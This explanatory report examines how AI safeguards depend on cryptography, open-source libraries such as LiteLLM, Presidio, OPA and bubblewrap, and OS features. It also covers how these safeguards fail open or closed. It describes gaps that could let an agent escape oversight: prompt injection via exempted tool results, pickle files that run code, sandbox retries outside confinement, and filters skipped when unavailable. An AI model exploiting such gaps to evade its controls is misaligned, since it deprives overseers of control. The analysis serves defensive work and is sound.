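An attestation report is only as trustworthy as its signature. Signatures use public-key cryptography. The signer keeps a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This is secure as long as nobody can calculate the private key from the public one. A similar method lets two computers agree on an encryption key over a connection that others can observe.

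Thousands of products use the same few algorithms, so a weakness in one algorithm could disable several safeguards at once, which is known as a common-cause failure.

| Safeguard | What it needs cryptography for | What could happen if the algorithm failed | Who would have to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed releases | Showing that a package or update came from its publisher | A tampered sandbox or agent could pass as genuine | The registry or publisher, and everyone who checks the signature |
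| Remote attestation | Showing that a report came from a genuine chip | A false report could persuade the developer to release a key | The chip vendor and the developer |
| Protection of model weights | Agreeing on keys to encrypt the weights in transit | Someone who recorded the transfer could decrypt it | The developer and the cloud provider |
| Outbound proxies | Confirming the identity of an approved server | An attacker could impersonate that server | Certificate issuers, server operators and software makers |

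This risk became much more concrete on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers found them while testing unreleased models and reported them to the US government. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

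Experts based post-quantum algorithms on different mathematics that quantum computers should not be able to break easily. The main US standards are ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new weaknesses do not affect these standards.

That point caused some confusion because Anthropic had published papers on the mathematics behind both standards only days earlier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked those papers to a warning that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December. The companies have since clarified that the weaknesses they reported to the government are unrelated. The published attack is also far from practical, as it would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers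 say*.

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or explain how much an attack would cost. They also did not explain whether an attack would let someone forge signatures, read encrypted traffic or both. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether another group has already made the same discovery.

The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda tried to work out the answer from the NSA's advice. The agency told operators to look for several algorithms, including the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older and widely used method. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda concluded that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Ryan Hurst, who has worked on migrations of this kind, is less sure. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), he pointed out that the NSA already preferred larger curves and RSA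 in earlier guidance, so the list might have looked the same without any new attack. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported from two unnamed sources that the research did not break RSA-2048, which fits Valsorda's reading but does not confirm it.

If Valsorda is right, some safeguards are more at risk than others. The npm registry, which delivers part of Claude Code's sandbox, signs packages with P-256, one of the curves he suspects. Intel's TDX reports also use P-256, while AMD's SEV-SNP reports use the larger P-384. To attack a user, someone who forged a package signature would also have to deliver the altered package, for example by impersonating the registry.

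Developers typically encrypt stored model weights with algorithms such as AES, which do not use public keys and will largely remain in place after the move to post-quantum standards. The key exchange used when weights move between data centres is more likely to be vulnerable. Someone who recorded such a transfer years ago could later decrypt it with a quantum computer, even if the connection is upgraded now.

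Signatures are slower to replace. Hurst explains that adding a new trusted key does not protect a computer that still accepts the old one, because an attacker can keep forging signatures under the old key. Anthropic and OpenAI can set a deadline for their own systems but not for npm, Intel or the Linux distributions. Some hardware may not be upgradable. Hurst suggests asking vendors, before buying a device, how they would change the algorithm it uses to check its own firmware, because the customer might have to replace the board.

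## Which open-source libraries do safeguards run through?

Sandboxes and network rules limit what an agent can reach. Other safeguards check the text going into and out of a model, or the actions the model requests. Companies often build these checks from open-source libraries.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer asks for a refund and gives an email address. The shop's software sends the message to a gateway, a server that passes requests to one or more models. The gateway calls another program, which looks for personal data and replaces the email address with a placeholder. The message then goes to an inference server, which runs the model on the shop's own chips. The model outputs a request to refund $80 using the refund tool. Before issuing the refund, the agent software uses a policy engine to check whether the shop's rules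 allow it. A logging system records each step for later review.

| Step | Typical library | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Giving programs one interface to many companies' models |
| Personal-data check | Presidio | Removing personal data from text and images |
| Inference server | vLLM | Running models quickly and cheaply |
| Policy engine | Open Policy Agent | Controlling access in cloud software |
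| Logging | OpenTelemetry | Tracing faults and delays in server software |

### How a gateway guardrail works

A guardrail here is a check that the gateway runs on a request or a response. An administrator chooses when it runs. LiteLLM's *Guardrails* describes four modes, and *Custom Guardrail* explains which ones can change the text.

| Mode | When the check runs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
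| `pre_call` | Before the model receives the request | Mask text or block the request |
| `during_call` | While the model is working on the request | Block only |
| `post_call` | After the model has responded | Mask text or block the response |
| `logging_only` | After the exchange is over | Record a verdict |

The choice of mode matters for personal data because, with `during_call`, the model receives the customer's email address before the check finishes. LiteLLM holds back the answer until then, but if another company hosts the model, the shop has already sent that company the address.

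A LiteLLM guardrail runs only on requests that name it, unless the administrator sets `default_on`. Administrators can also exempt the results of tool calls from many of the guardrails. This is risky for agents, because an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page or file usually reach the model as a tool result.

LiteLLM often passes the text to an outside service for checking. If that service fails, the integration for the security company Gray Swan lets the request through by default (LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*), while the one for EnkryptAI raises an error (LiteLLM's *EnkryptAI Guardrails*).

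To forward requests, the gateway needs a key for every model provider the company uses, plus one for each outside guardrail service. With these keys kept in one place, the company's other programs need only a key to the gateway, and without a provider's key they cannot bypass the checks. But anyone who takes over the gateway gets all the keys. Attackers who tampered with two LiteLLM releases in March 2026 wrote code to steal such credentials, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

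### Open Policy Agent

Programs can use Open Policy Agent (OPA) to check whether a requested action is allowed. The program sends OPA a description of the action, and OPA compares it with rules written in a language called Rego. A shop's rule might be `allow if { input.tool == "refund"; input.amount <= 100 }`, which permits refunds of up to $100. OPA's developers built it for cloud software, but it also suits AI agents because a tool call is a request with a name and values.

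OPA only returns a decision, so the agent software has to query it before every tool call and block the call if the request is denied. As with cloud permissions, an action the rule allows can still be a mistake, such as an $80 refund to the wrong customer.

Styra created Open Policy Agent (OPA) and sold products based on it. The project belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the open-source foundation that also hosts Kubernetes. On 20 August 2025, the project announced that its creators and many of Styra's staff had joined Apple, which uses OPA to control access to its cloud services. Apple did not buy Styra or its assets, according to Cloud Native Now's *Apple Buys Styra Brains, OPA Remains Open*.

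The announcement promised no change to OPA's governance, licence or list of maintainers. Styra's former staff also began moving several of the company's tools, including its commercial version of OPA, into the OPA project. The promise about maintainers held at first, and in December 2025 CNCF still listed the same 11 people, six of them now at Apple, four at Microsoft and one at Google.

Most of OPA's maintainers worked for a single company both before the move (Styra) and after it (Apple). Styra's business depended on OPA, so it had a commercial reason to help outside users, whereas Apple mainly needs OPA to work for Apple. That still gives Apple a strong reason to keep OPA secure. Others could continue the project if Apple lost interest, because the foundation owns it, but nobody involved has taken on a safety mandate.

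### Why loading a model can run code

An inference server must load the model from a file before it can answer requests. Many companies download these files from Hugging Face, a public site that hosts more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and some of these make Python find a function by name and call it. Normally this rebuilds a table of numbers, but a malicious file can call a function that runs any command on the computer. The command runs as soon as the server loads the file, before the model produces any output, so the gateway's guardrails and OPA cannot stop it.

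In February 2024, researchers reported about a hundred models on Hugging Face that contained this kind of code (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, now has a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`, which rejects functions outside an approved list.

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by containing no instructions. The file starts with a short header that gives the name, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the rest is the numbers themselves. The loading program only has to copy them into memory, though it could still have a bug. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a 2023 review of the safetensors library by the security company Trail of Bits.

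A model stored in the safetensors format may still have been trained to misbehave, and many models come with separate Python code that the user also has to run. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a matching fingerprint shows only that a file is unchanged. It cannot show how the model was trained, because repeating the training would produce different numbers.

Scanners look for dangerous instructions in model files before anyone loads them. Most of their maintainers are security companies. Trail of Bits makes Fickling. Protect AI, which Palo Alto Networks bought in 2025, makes ModelScan and a commercial scanner called Guardian. Picklescan, however, began as a project by one developer, Matthieu Maitre. The companies that sell scanners come closer to having a safety mandate than most other maintainers here.

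Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the most severe verdict. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Picklescan, Guardian and JFrog's scanner with malicious files and found that all three missed some. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe, and using safetensors is better protection than scanning a pickle file.

### Counting the dependencies of one safeguard

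Presidio finds email addresses and phone numbers by their patterns. Names have no fixed pattern, so it depends on a language-processing library to find them, by default spaCy from the company Explosion.

Presidio (2026) lists six direct dependencies for its text-analysis package, presidio-analyzer, including spaCy. spaCy itself has 20 dependencies, according to Explosion's *spacy 3.8.20* (2026). Pydantic appears on both lists, so presidio-analyzer brings in at least 25 packages through its direct dependencies and theirs. Explosion has since withdrawn that release of spaCy, so the current list may differ slightly.

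The full number is higher, because the other packages have dependencies too. The simplest way to find it is to install presidio-analyzer in an empty Python environment and count the packages this adds. The count can vary with the operating system and the installation date.

A bug in an indirect dependency can also affect a safeguard. spaCy needs a library called thinc, which needs another called blis. In February 2025, a bug in blis affected CodeGate, a security gateway for AI coding assistants that used Presidio. The developer aponcedeleonch (2025) explained in *Monitor presidio-analyzer releases to bump numpy* that the team had to stay on an older version of spaCy to avoid the bug.

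The people who can publish each package are harder to count because PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, gives upload rights to accounts, which several people may share. Snyk's *spacy* lists three maintainers for spaCy. PyPI's *Explosion* shows that a single account, Explosion, has 52 projects, including thinc and another library that spaCy needs. Someone who took over that account could probably tamper with several of the packages Presidio depends on at once.

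An automated process on GitHub publishes Presidio's releases, and PyPI accepts this process in place of a personal password. This leaves fewer passwords to steal, but anyone who can start or change the process may be able to publish a release, and it isn't public how many people can. It is also unclear who now pays for Presidio. Its March 2026 release came from Microsoft's GitHub account, but by August beamforai's *data-privacy-stack/presidio* listed the code under a different organisation.

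Safeguards that look independent can depend on the same libraries. Guardrails AI, a library that checks model inputs and outputs, depends on LiteLLM, according to DepScope's *guardrails-ai*. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails lists Presidio as a dependency, though it may be optional. A company that runs both Presidio and NeMo Guardrails may think it has two separate checks for personal data, but one faulty Presidio release could break both.

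### Studies of larger systems

Cesarano and Monperrus made a similar count for a whole AI system. They selected 48 open-source projects with documented use in real products, covering every job from collecting training data to monitoring a finished product. The 48 projects declared 4,664 direct dependencies, and tracing the dependencies of those dependencies led to 11,508 packages. The whole system had about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines from dependencies for every line in the 48 projects.

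No single company is likely to run all 48 projects, so these numbers are too high for a typical deployment. They also exclude the Linux kernel and graphics drivers that the software needs to run, and the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

*Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) examined who controls such packages. Its sample of 39 Python libraries depended on 88 further packages, and 128 PyPI accounts maintained the code. The study promotes replacements that need no outside packages, which gave its authors a reason to stress the risk, but an attacker might still need to control only one of those accounts.

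Models can also depend on other models, for example when a developer adapts an existing one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* cites earlier research that found these links are often implicit and poorly tracked. A company may therefore be unable to tell whether its content filter descends from a model with a known flaw.

### The truck factor

Counting packages and accounts does not show how many people understand the code. The truck factor, named for the scenario of developers being hit by a truck, is the smallest number of developers whose departure would stall a project. A common way to estimate it is to use the history of changes to identify who knows each file, then remove the most knowledgeable developers one at a time until more than half of the files have nobody left who knows them. The number removed is the estimated truck factor.

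*The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) estimated the truck factor, the number of developers a project can lose before it is in serious trouble, for 24 software projects. The median was 17, and a few very high values raised the mean to about 109. The paper then simulated five scenarios in which developers relied on generative AI and so knew less of their own code. Of the 120 resulting estimates, 86 were lower than the original, typically by two developers. The projects were not specifically AI software, but losing two experts would matter far more to a small library than to a project with 17.

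spaCy may be closer to the small end. Explosion had 10 to 15 people working on it by 2022 but has since become a small company again, and its co-founder Matthew Honnibal has returned to working on the code himself (Explosion's *Back to our roots company update*). In one recent year, ecosyste.ms counted only 52 changes from 16 people, and a single person made about 69% of them.

The count of changes suggests that current work on spaCy depends heavily on one developer, although such a count is only a rough guide. Former employees may still know the code well. Explosion still maintains spaCy. It published eight releases between March and November 2026, and Snyk rates the project's maintenance as healthy.

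## What happens when the underlying feature is deprecated or changed?

Even an active, well-staffed project can break a safeguard by withdrawing a feature or restricting who may use it. Its maintainers often deprecate the feature first, telling people to stop using it because they may remove it. They usually have good reasons, but they are thinking of their own users, of whom AI developers may be a small or recent group.

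### Apple's deprecated sandbox command

Coding agents on the Mac start the Seatbelt sandbox with Apple's deprecated `sandbox-exec` command. Published accounts give different dates for the deprecation, from 2016 to 2019.

Old manual pages narrow down when Apple deprecated the sandbox-exec command. Apple's *sandbox-exec(1)* (2008) has no warning. Apple's *SANDBOX-EXEC(1)* (2017) has "DEPRECATED" at the top and an instruction for developers to adopt App Sandbox, Apple's system for ordinary apps. The same page came with macOS Mojave in 2018, as Apple's *mojave man page for sandbox-exec* (2017) shows. Apple therefore deprecated the command no later than March 2017. That rules out 2019, but 2016 remains possible because an earlier revision may have had the same warning.

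A program can also sandbox itself by calling `sandbox_init`. Apple deprecated this function even earlier. Apple's *osx man page for sandbox_init* (2011) already includes the deprecation notice.

Seatbelt itself is not deprecated, though the developer Simon Willison said on Hacker News that it was before correcting himself. Apple still needs Seatbelt for its own purposes because App Sandbox runs on the same underlying code.

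An Apple support engineer who signs as Quinn explained the company's reasoning in *Crashing in sandbox-exec (FB16964888)*, a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum. A user had posted a bug report by Jade Lovelace, who works on Lix, a tool for building software. The report said `sandbox-exec` crashed when a profile listed a very large number of files. Quinn replied that Apple did not support the profile language because it had never documented it for outside developers. Quinn agreed that web browsers use the same library, but said Apple considers all of it an implementation detail. Apple's engineers regularly have to choose between improving such details and keeping other companies' products working, and a public promise to keep the language stable would make that choice harder.

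The lack of documentation also leaves developers guessing about what their rules do. In November 2026, a developer on Apple's *App Sandbox* forum asked whether permission to write inside a folder also covers creating that folder, and whether there was any supported way to check a profile before using it. Anyone who writes a Seatbelt profile for a coding agent has to answer the same questions, mostly by experiment.

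### What changed in macOS 27

For about nine years, the warning on `sandbox-exec` had little visible effect. In 2026, Apple withdrew a related feature of `sandbox_init`, five ready-made profiles that a program could select by name instead of supplying its own. One blocked internet access, and another blocked nearly every operating-system service. Apple's *SANDBOX_INIT(3)* (2017) had already marked all five as deprecated.

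OpenSSH, the most widely used software for logging in to remote computers, used the strictest of these profiles on the Mac. In June 2026, a user reported that OpenSSH no longer compiled with a test version of Apple's new developer tools. In August, Janiyan (2026, *sandbox-darwin.c*) traced the failure to the profile's name, which the tools no longer recognised. In the macOS 27 manual, Apple forbids all five profiles in programs built with the new development kit and warns that "Processes opting into them will be killed on attempt to do so."

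Within a day, the OpenSSH developer Darren Tucker changed the build script to check whether the profile exists and to leave out the Seatbelt sandbox if it doesn't (Tucker, 2026, *sandbox-darwin.c*). Janiyan confirmed that OpenSSH then compiled on a macOS 27 beta, but a copy built this way has no Seatbelt protection. Tucker asked for help with a replacement, especially from Apple.

Ingo Schwarze made a different choice for mandoc, the program that formats manual pages. It had used another of the five profiles since 2016. Its build script already checked for the profile, so he expected mandoc to compile without changes and run without a sandbox. He nevertheless deleted the sandbox code, announcing the change in *sandbox-darwin.c* (Schwarze, 2026). He argued that Mac users who noticed security code written for their system might assume it was protecting them, even though the build had switched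 it off.

Schwarze also pointed out that Apple had adopted mandoc as the Mac's default manual formatter in 2022. As far as he knew, nobody at Apple had contacted him before removing a feature that mandoc used, and he couldn't recall ever reaching anyone there. If Apple did not warn the author of a program it ships with every Mac, the developer of a coding agent should not count on a warning either.

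The macOS 27 change does not appear to affect the agents, because they supply their own profiles. Codex generates its policies as it runs, according to Simon Willison's Weblog, and Anthropic's sandbox-runtime writes a profile from the user's settings. Janiyan's build also showed that `sandbox_init` and the sandbox library were still present in the beta, with only the named profile missing. Janiyan checked only that these parts existed and did not run anything under a custom profile. But macOS 27 has been out for months, and OpenAI still tells Mac users that Codex's sandbox works without any setup.

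If Apple ever did the same to custom profiles, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Microsoft's MXC would all lose their macOS sandbox in the same update. The browsers' use of the library gives Apple a reason to be careful. But Apple could keep the library and remove only the `sandbox-exec` command, which would break the agents without affecting the browsers.

### Sandboxed zsh commands on macOS 26

A safeguard can also break when a supplier changes something outside the sandbox. A strict Seatbelt profile forbids everything it does not list, so it works only while its author knows everything the confined programs need.

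On macOS 26, zsh, the Mac's default shell, reads several values describing the hardware when it starts. If the sandbox profile does not allow this, zsh quits without running the command or printing an error message. Bash works normally under the same profile. A user reported the problem to Cursor in *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, linked it to an earlier report about Claude Code, and said that sandboxed commands had worked on the previous version of macOS.

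Cursor's staff reproduced the failure with the user's minimal profile but not with Cursor's own profile, which allows more of these reads. The user's problem later disappeared without explanation, so something else may have caused it in Cursor. Before then, Cursor had suggested turning the sandbox off.

Codex had a similar problem with the compiler for Mojo, a programming language. As a developer explained in *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, the compiler crashed because Codex's profile did not let it read the size of the processor's caches. That information is harmless, and probably nobody had thought to list it in the profile.

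Cursor's broader allowlist kept zsh working through a macOS update that broke a stricter one. A developer who wants fewer complaints after each release will be tempted to allow more than the agent needs.

### Ubuntu's restriction on user namespaces

Bubblewrap relies on the administrator-like powers that a user namespace gives an ordinary program, but attackers can use the same powers to reach flaws in the kernel. John Johansen, who works on AppArmor, Ubuntu's system of security rules for individual programs, explained the restriction to Koskovich in *Apparmor breaking nsjail in AOSP*. He wrote that the developers had to act because so many exploit chains (series of flaws that an attacker uses one after another) involved user namespaces.

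Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has let an unlisted program create a user namespace but denied it the powers that normally come with one, including the power to mount folders. Bubblewrap builds its sandbox out of mounts, so it fails.

The Ubuntu developers knew that restricting unprivileged user namespaces would break legitimate software. They searched Ubuntu's packages for programs that need user namespaces, and by December 2023 they had written exceptions for Firefox, Steam, Slack and others. They deliberately left out bubblewrap because, as Garcia explains in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, it comes installed on Ubuntu Desktop and will start any program it is given. With an exception, malware could have launched itself through bubblewrap and avoided the restriction.

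That reasoning was sound, and the restriction caused AI developers no problems at the time because Anthropic and OpenAI built their bubblewrap sandboxes after it was already in place. But it did break security controls in other software. Koskovich reported that Ubuntu 24.04 had broken nsjail, which isolates Android builds. Martin Pitt found that it also broke Cockpit, a server management tool that used a user namespace to isolate its web server and browser. He called that isolation "absolutely crucial" for Cockpit's security. Johansen confirmed that the change was intentional.

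Ubuntu has since found a compromise, an AppArmor profile that lets bubblewrap set up a sandbox but denies the extra powers to the programs inside it. Ubuntu 25.04 includes this profile by default. On 24.04, Codex users following OpenAI's guide have to install two packages, copy the profile into place and load it. If that fails, the guide gives a command that turns off the restriction for every program on the computer.

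A Cursor staff member suggested the same command in *AppArmor cursor-sandbox profile incomplete on Linux*. Cursor has its own AppArmor profile, but users found it lacked several permissions. The staff member called the command "less secure" and had no date for a proper fix.

Turning off the restriction gives up some protection for the whole machine in exchange for a working agent sandbox. This can be a reasonable choice on a personal laptop, because Ubuntu 23.10 ran without the restriction by default and an agent without a sandbox can change any file that its user can. It is much harder to justify on a server with many users. The agent's sandbox also depends on the kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw through a user namespace could defeat both protections. Loading the profile avoids this tradeoff, but it takes several commands instead of one, so a user who just wants the warning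 to go away may well turn off the restriction instead.

Johansen expects Ubuntu to tighten its exceptions further and says other distributions are considering their own restrictions. AI developers will probably face this problem on more systems.

### Bubblewrap's 2026 releases

On systems that block user namespaces, bubblewrap could once run in setuid mode, with full administrator rights. After the April 2026 flaw in that mode, bubblewrap's maintainers turned setuid support off by default in *Release 0.11.2* but let packagers turn it back on. Version 0.12.0, released in August, removed that option.

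According to McVittie, two older flaws, from 2016 and 2020, also affected only setuid installations. Without setuid mode, a bug in bubblewrap is much less likely to give an attacker control of the whole machine, and the maintainers have one fewer configuration to check.

Bubblewrap 0.12.0 also fixed the flaw that let every earlier version create files outside the sandbox. This could happen only while bubblewrap was setting up the sandbox, so a command already running inside could not use the flaw to escape. Bubblewrap created the files with the permissions of the user who started it, who is usually not an administrator. The flaw was still serious for coding agents, because a developer's account typically holds the source code and login keys that the sandbox is meant to protect.

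The maintainers did not adapt the fix for older versions, which McVittie attributes to the fix's complexity. Distributions with long support periods often keep an old version of a program and add only security patches. In this case, their packagers have to write the patch themselves or move to 0.12.0, which could delay the fix even for people who never used setuid mode.

McVittie argues that nobody needs setuid mode any more, since essentially all modern distributions support user namespaces. The large distributions do support them, although Ubuntu now attaches conditions. Removing setuid mode is most likely to hurt people who run specially hardened systems. Arch Linux, for example, had an optional setuid bubblewrap package for its hardened kernel. Bubblewrap's maintainers removed setuid mode because user namespaces had made it unnecessary, while Ubuntu restricted user namespaces because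 attackers were using them. Both decisions make sense, but together they leave a security-conscious administrator with fewer ways to run a sandboxed agent.

### The closure of Perspective API

When an online service shuts down, its users cannot keep running the old version. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched the free Perspective API in 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. It scores text from 0 to 1 for how "toxic" it is, meaning how rude or disrespectful.

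AI developers later found another use for Perspective. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to score their models' output and reduce harmful training data. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

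Jigsaw will shut the service down on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced, demand for a separate tool has fallen and the company wants to work on other problems. The company does not offer help with moving to a replacement.

Perspective had already caused trouble by changing without notice. Jigsaw retrained the model behind it from time to time and did not let users stay on an older version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text for testing models, with a later version of the service. The number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 models in another well-known benchmark. A developer who compared a new model with older published results could have seen an improvement that came entirely from changes to the scoring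 tool.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. This would rarely matter for a short comment, but a chatbot's answer is often much longer, and anything offensive past that limit would not have affected the score.

It is unclear what most AI developers have switched to. The best-documented move is in comment moderation, where the makers of the forum software Discourse are directing users to general-purpose language models, according to the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. One forum owner there complained that the older version of Google's Gemini Flash they had tried was not good enough for their community.

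Hartmann and colleagues reviewed the main alternatives and found problems with all of them.

| Alternative | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Open source, so users can keep a copy | Trained on Jigsaw's data, and covers 7 languages where Perspective covers 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free | OpenAI may change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | Downloadable, and users can write their own definition of harm | Scores depend on that definition, and few users keep careful track of its versions |

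Perspective's closure probably does more damage to research than to products already in use. OpenAI, Meta and Google all make their own classifiers, so they can filter output without Perspective. But from January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat an old Perspective measurement or score a new model in the same way. To preserve at least a fixed record, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data. Meta, by contrast, transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons in 2022.

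### The case for removing old features

As long as an old feature remains, maintainers have to test it with every release and attackers can look for flaws in it, even if few people use it. In bubblewrap, three security flaws in ten years affected only a mode that most distributions had abandoned. Ubuntu's restriction makes kernel attacks harder on millions of computers, and most of their owners have never run a coding agent. It would be unreasonable to ask either project to leave everyone else exposed to save AI developers some work.

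The security argument is weaker for Apple's named profiles. OpenSSH and mandoc used them to limit what an attacker could do, and both now have less protection on new Macs. Apple may have good technical reasons, but Schwarze knew of no replacement that a free program distributed as source code could use. Apple's official answer is App Sandbox. Quinn noted that programs other than apps can use it, but doubted that it would solve Lovelace's problem. The security argument does not apply to Perspective, which Jigsaw closed for lack of demand. Hartmann and colleagues would say, though, that researchers had relied on Perspective for too long.

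Longer notice would not necessarily have helped. Apple deprecated `sandbox_init` about fifteen years before the named profiles stopped working, and OpenSSH was still using it when they did. Bubblewrap's maintainers gave four months' notice, but few people had trouble because most had already switched to user namespaces. Anthropic and OpenAI chose `sandbox-exec` years after Apple deprecated it, presumably because nothing else on the Mac let them confine arbitrary commands so easily.

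## What does a safeguard do when something beneath it fails?

If a safeguard can't run because something it depends on is missing or broken, the system can either continue without it (failing open) or stop (failing closed). Developers usually choose between these in advance with a default setting. When a system fails open, its users may never notice that the safeguard has stopped working. Competing products have opposite defaults, and so do different parts of Claude Code.

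### Coding agents

Claude Code's sandbox fails open. If bubblewrap or socat is missing, commands run without the sandbox. Administrators can set `failIfUnavailable` to make Claude Code exit at startup instead. That setting also stops Claude Code from starting on native Windows, where it has no sandbox.

`failIfUnavailable` covers only a sandbox that cannot start. When a working sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry the command outside it, and administrators have to turn that off separately. The retry usually needs approval, but according to Anthropic, if a user has already allowed all `curl` commands, `curl` can also run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

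Anthropic made the opposite choice for auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions so that the user doesn't have to. If the server returns no verdict on an action, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code refuses to run it, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes. This behavior affects many people, because most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, a change that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August. Failing closed probably causes little extra disruption here, because the main model also runs on remote servers, and an outage that stops the classifier will often stop the agent too.

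The instruction to fail closed may not reach Claude Code. A company can set `failIfUnavailable` for all its developers through settings that Claude Code downloads from Anthropic. As of April 2026, if that download failed on the first launch, Claude Code started without the company's settings, according to Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)*. Later launches use a saved copy. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* lists a setting that makes the program exit if it cannot fetch fresh settings. A company can also avoid the download by installing the settings as a file on each computer.

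If bubblewrap is missing, Codex shows a warning at startup and uses its bundled copy. Bubblewrap needs user namespaces whether it is bundled or installed, and if the computer blocks them, sandboxed commands fail with an error. In April 2026, OpenAI made this failure clearer on WSL1, an older version of Microsoft's Linux system for Windows that cannot create user namespaces. Codex now rejects sandboxed commands there before trying to start bubblewrap.

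An earlier version of Codex lost only part of its protection when namespaces were blocked. With a code change titled OpenAI's *fix*, it skipped the read-only mounts but still applied Landlock's rules. Commands still ran under some restrictions, though folders such as `.git` probably lost their extra protection. OpenAI has since switched to bubblewrap, so users now have to select the Landlock version themselves.

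Codex's automatic reviewer, which can approve requests in place of the user, also fails closed. According to OpenAI, the action does not run if the reviewer crashes, times out or returns something Codex cannot read.

### Content filters

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, checks prompts and answers with classifiers. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* warned that if the filter is down or too slow, "your request still completes without content filtering". The response has the same status code as a successful one. The only sign that filtering did not happen is an error deeper in the response, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

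Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. An application that does can fail closed by withholding any answer that contains the error. An application that skips the check will show users unfiltered text, and one that displays text as it arrives might show it before the error appears.

Google has a similar default for Model Armor, its service for detecting harmful content and attempts to manipulate a model. When customers connect it to Google's platform for Gemini models, the platform skips the check if Model Armor is unreachable, has an error, or isn't offered in the region, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Skipping the check is harder to justify in those regions than during a brief outage, because there it is always skipped. Google does report configuration errors, such as missing permissions, when the customer has chosen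 to block violations.

The same filter fails closed when a company calls it through LiteLLM, the open-source gateway. LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* lists `fail_on_error: true` as the default, so an error in Model Armor makes the request fail. LiteLLM also blocks attachments that it cannot submit for scanning, such as documents larger than Model Armor's 4 MB limit.

| Safeguard | What goes wrong | Default result |
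|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's sandbox | Bubblewrap or socat is missing | Commands run without a sandbox |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The server gives no verdict | The action does not run |
| Claude Code's company settings | The first download fails | Claude Code starts without them |
| Codex's sandbox | Bubblewrap is missing | A warning, then the bundled copy |
| Codex's sandbox | The computer blocks user namespaces | A warning, then sandboxed commands fail |
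| Codex's automatic reviewer | The review fails or times out | The action does not run |
| Azure OpenAI's filter | The filter is down or too slow | The answer arrives unfiltered |
| Model Armor on Google's platform | The filter is unreachable or has an error | The request continues unscreened |
| Model Armor through LiteLLM | The filter has an error | The request fails |

### OpenSSH's change of default

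OpenSSH, the remote login software, switched from failing open to failing closed in 2026. On Linux, its server uses a seccomp filter to confine the process that handles people who have not logged in yet. Before then, if the kernel did not install the filter, the server wrote a debugging message and continued without it.

On 24 May, Kaiser (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] sandbox-seccomp-filter* proposed recording the failure as an error instead. Administrators don't normally see debugging messages, so the sandbox "would silently be inactive". The OpenSSH developer Damien Miller replied the next day that it would be better to stop the process, and attached a patch that did so. Miller (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] sandbox-seccomp-filter* wrote that the old behaviour dated from when many Linux systems lacked seccomp, but that such systems should now be rare.

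OpenSSH adopted the change in version 10.4, released on 6 July, and a failure to install the filter is now fatal (OpenSSH, 2026). Anyone whose system lacks seccomp can still build the server without the filter, but must now choose to do so.

Miller's reasoning suggests that developers should revisit a fail-open default once nearly every system has the feature the safeguard depends on. This applies less well to Claude Code, because user namespaces are still unavailable on some computers, and bubblewrap and socat often have to be installed separately. Anthropic could still copy the other half of OpenSSH's solution by requiring users to confirm that they want to continue without the sandbox they turned on.

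### Choosing a default

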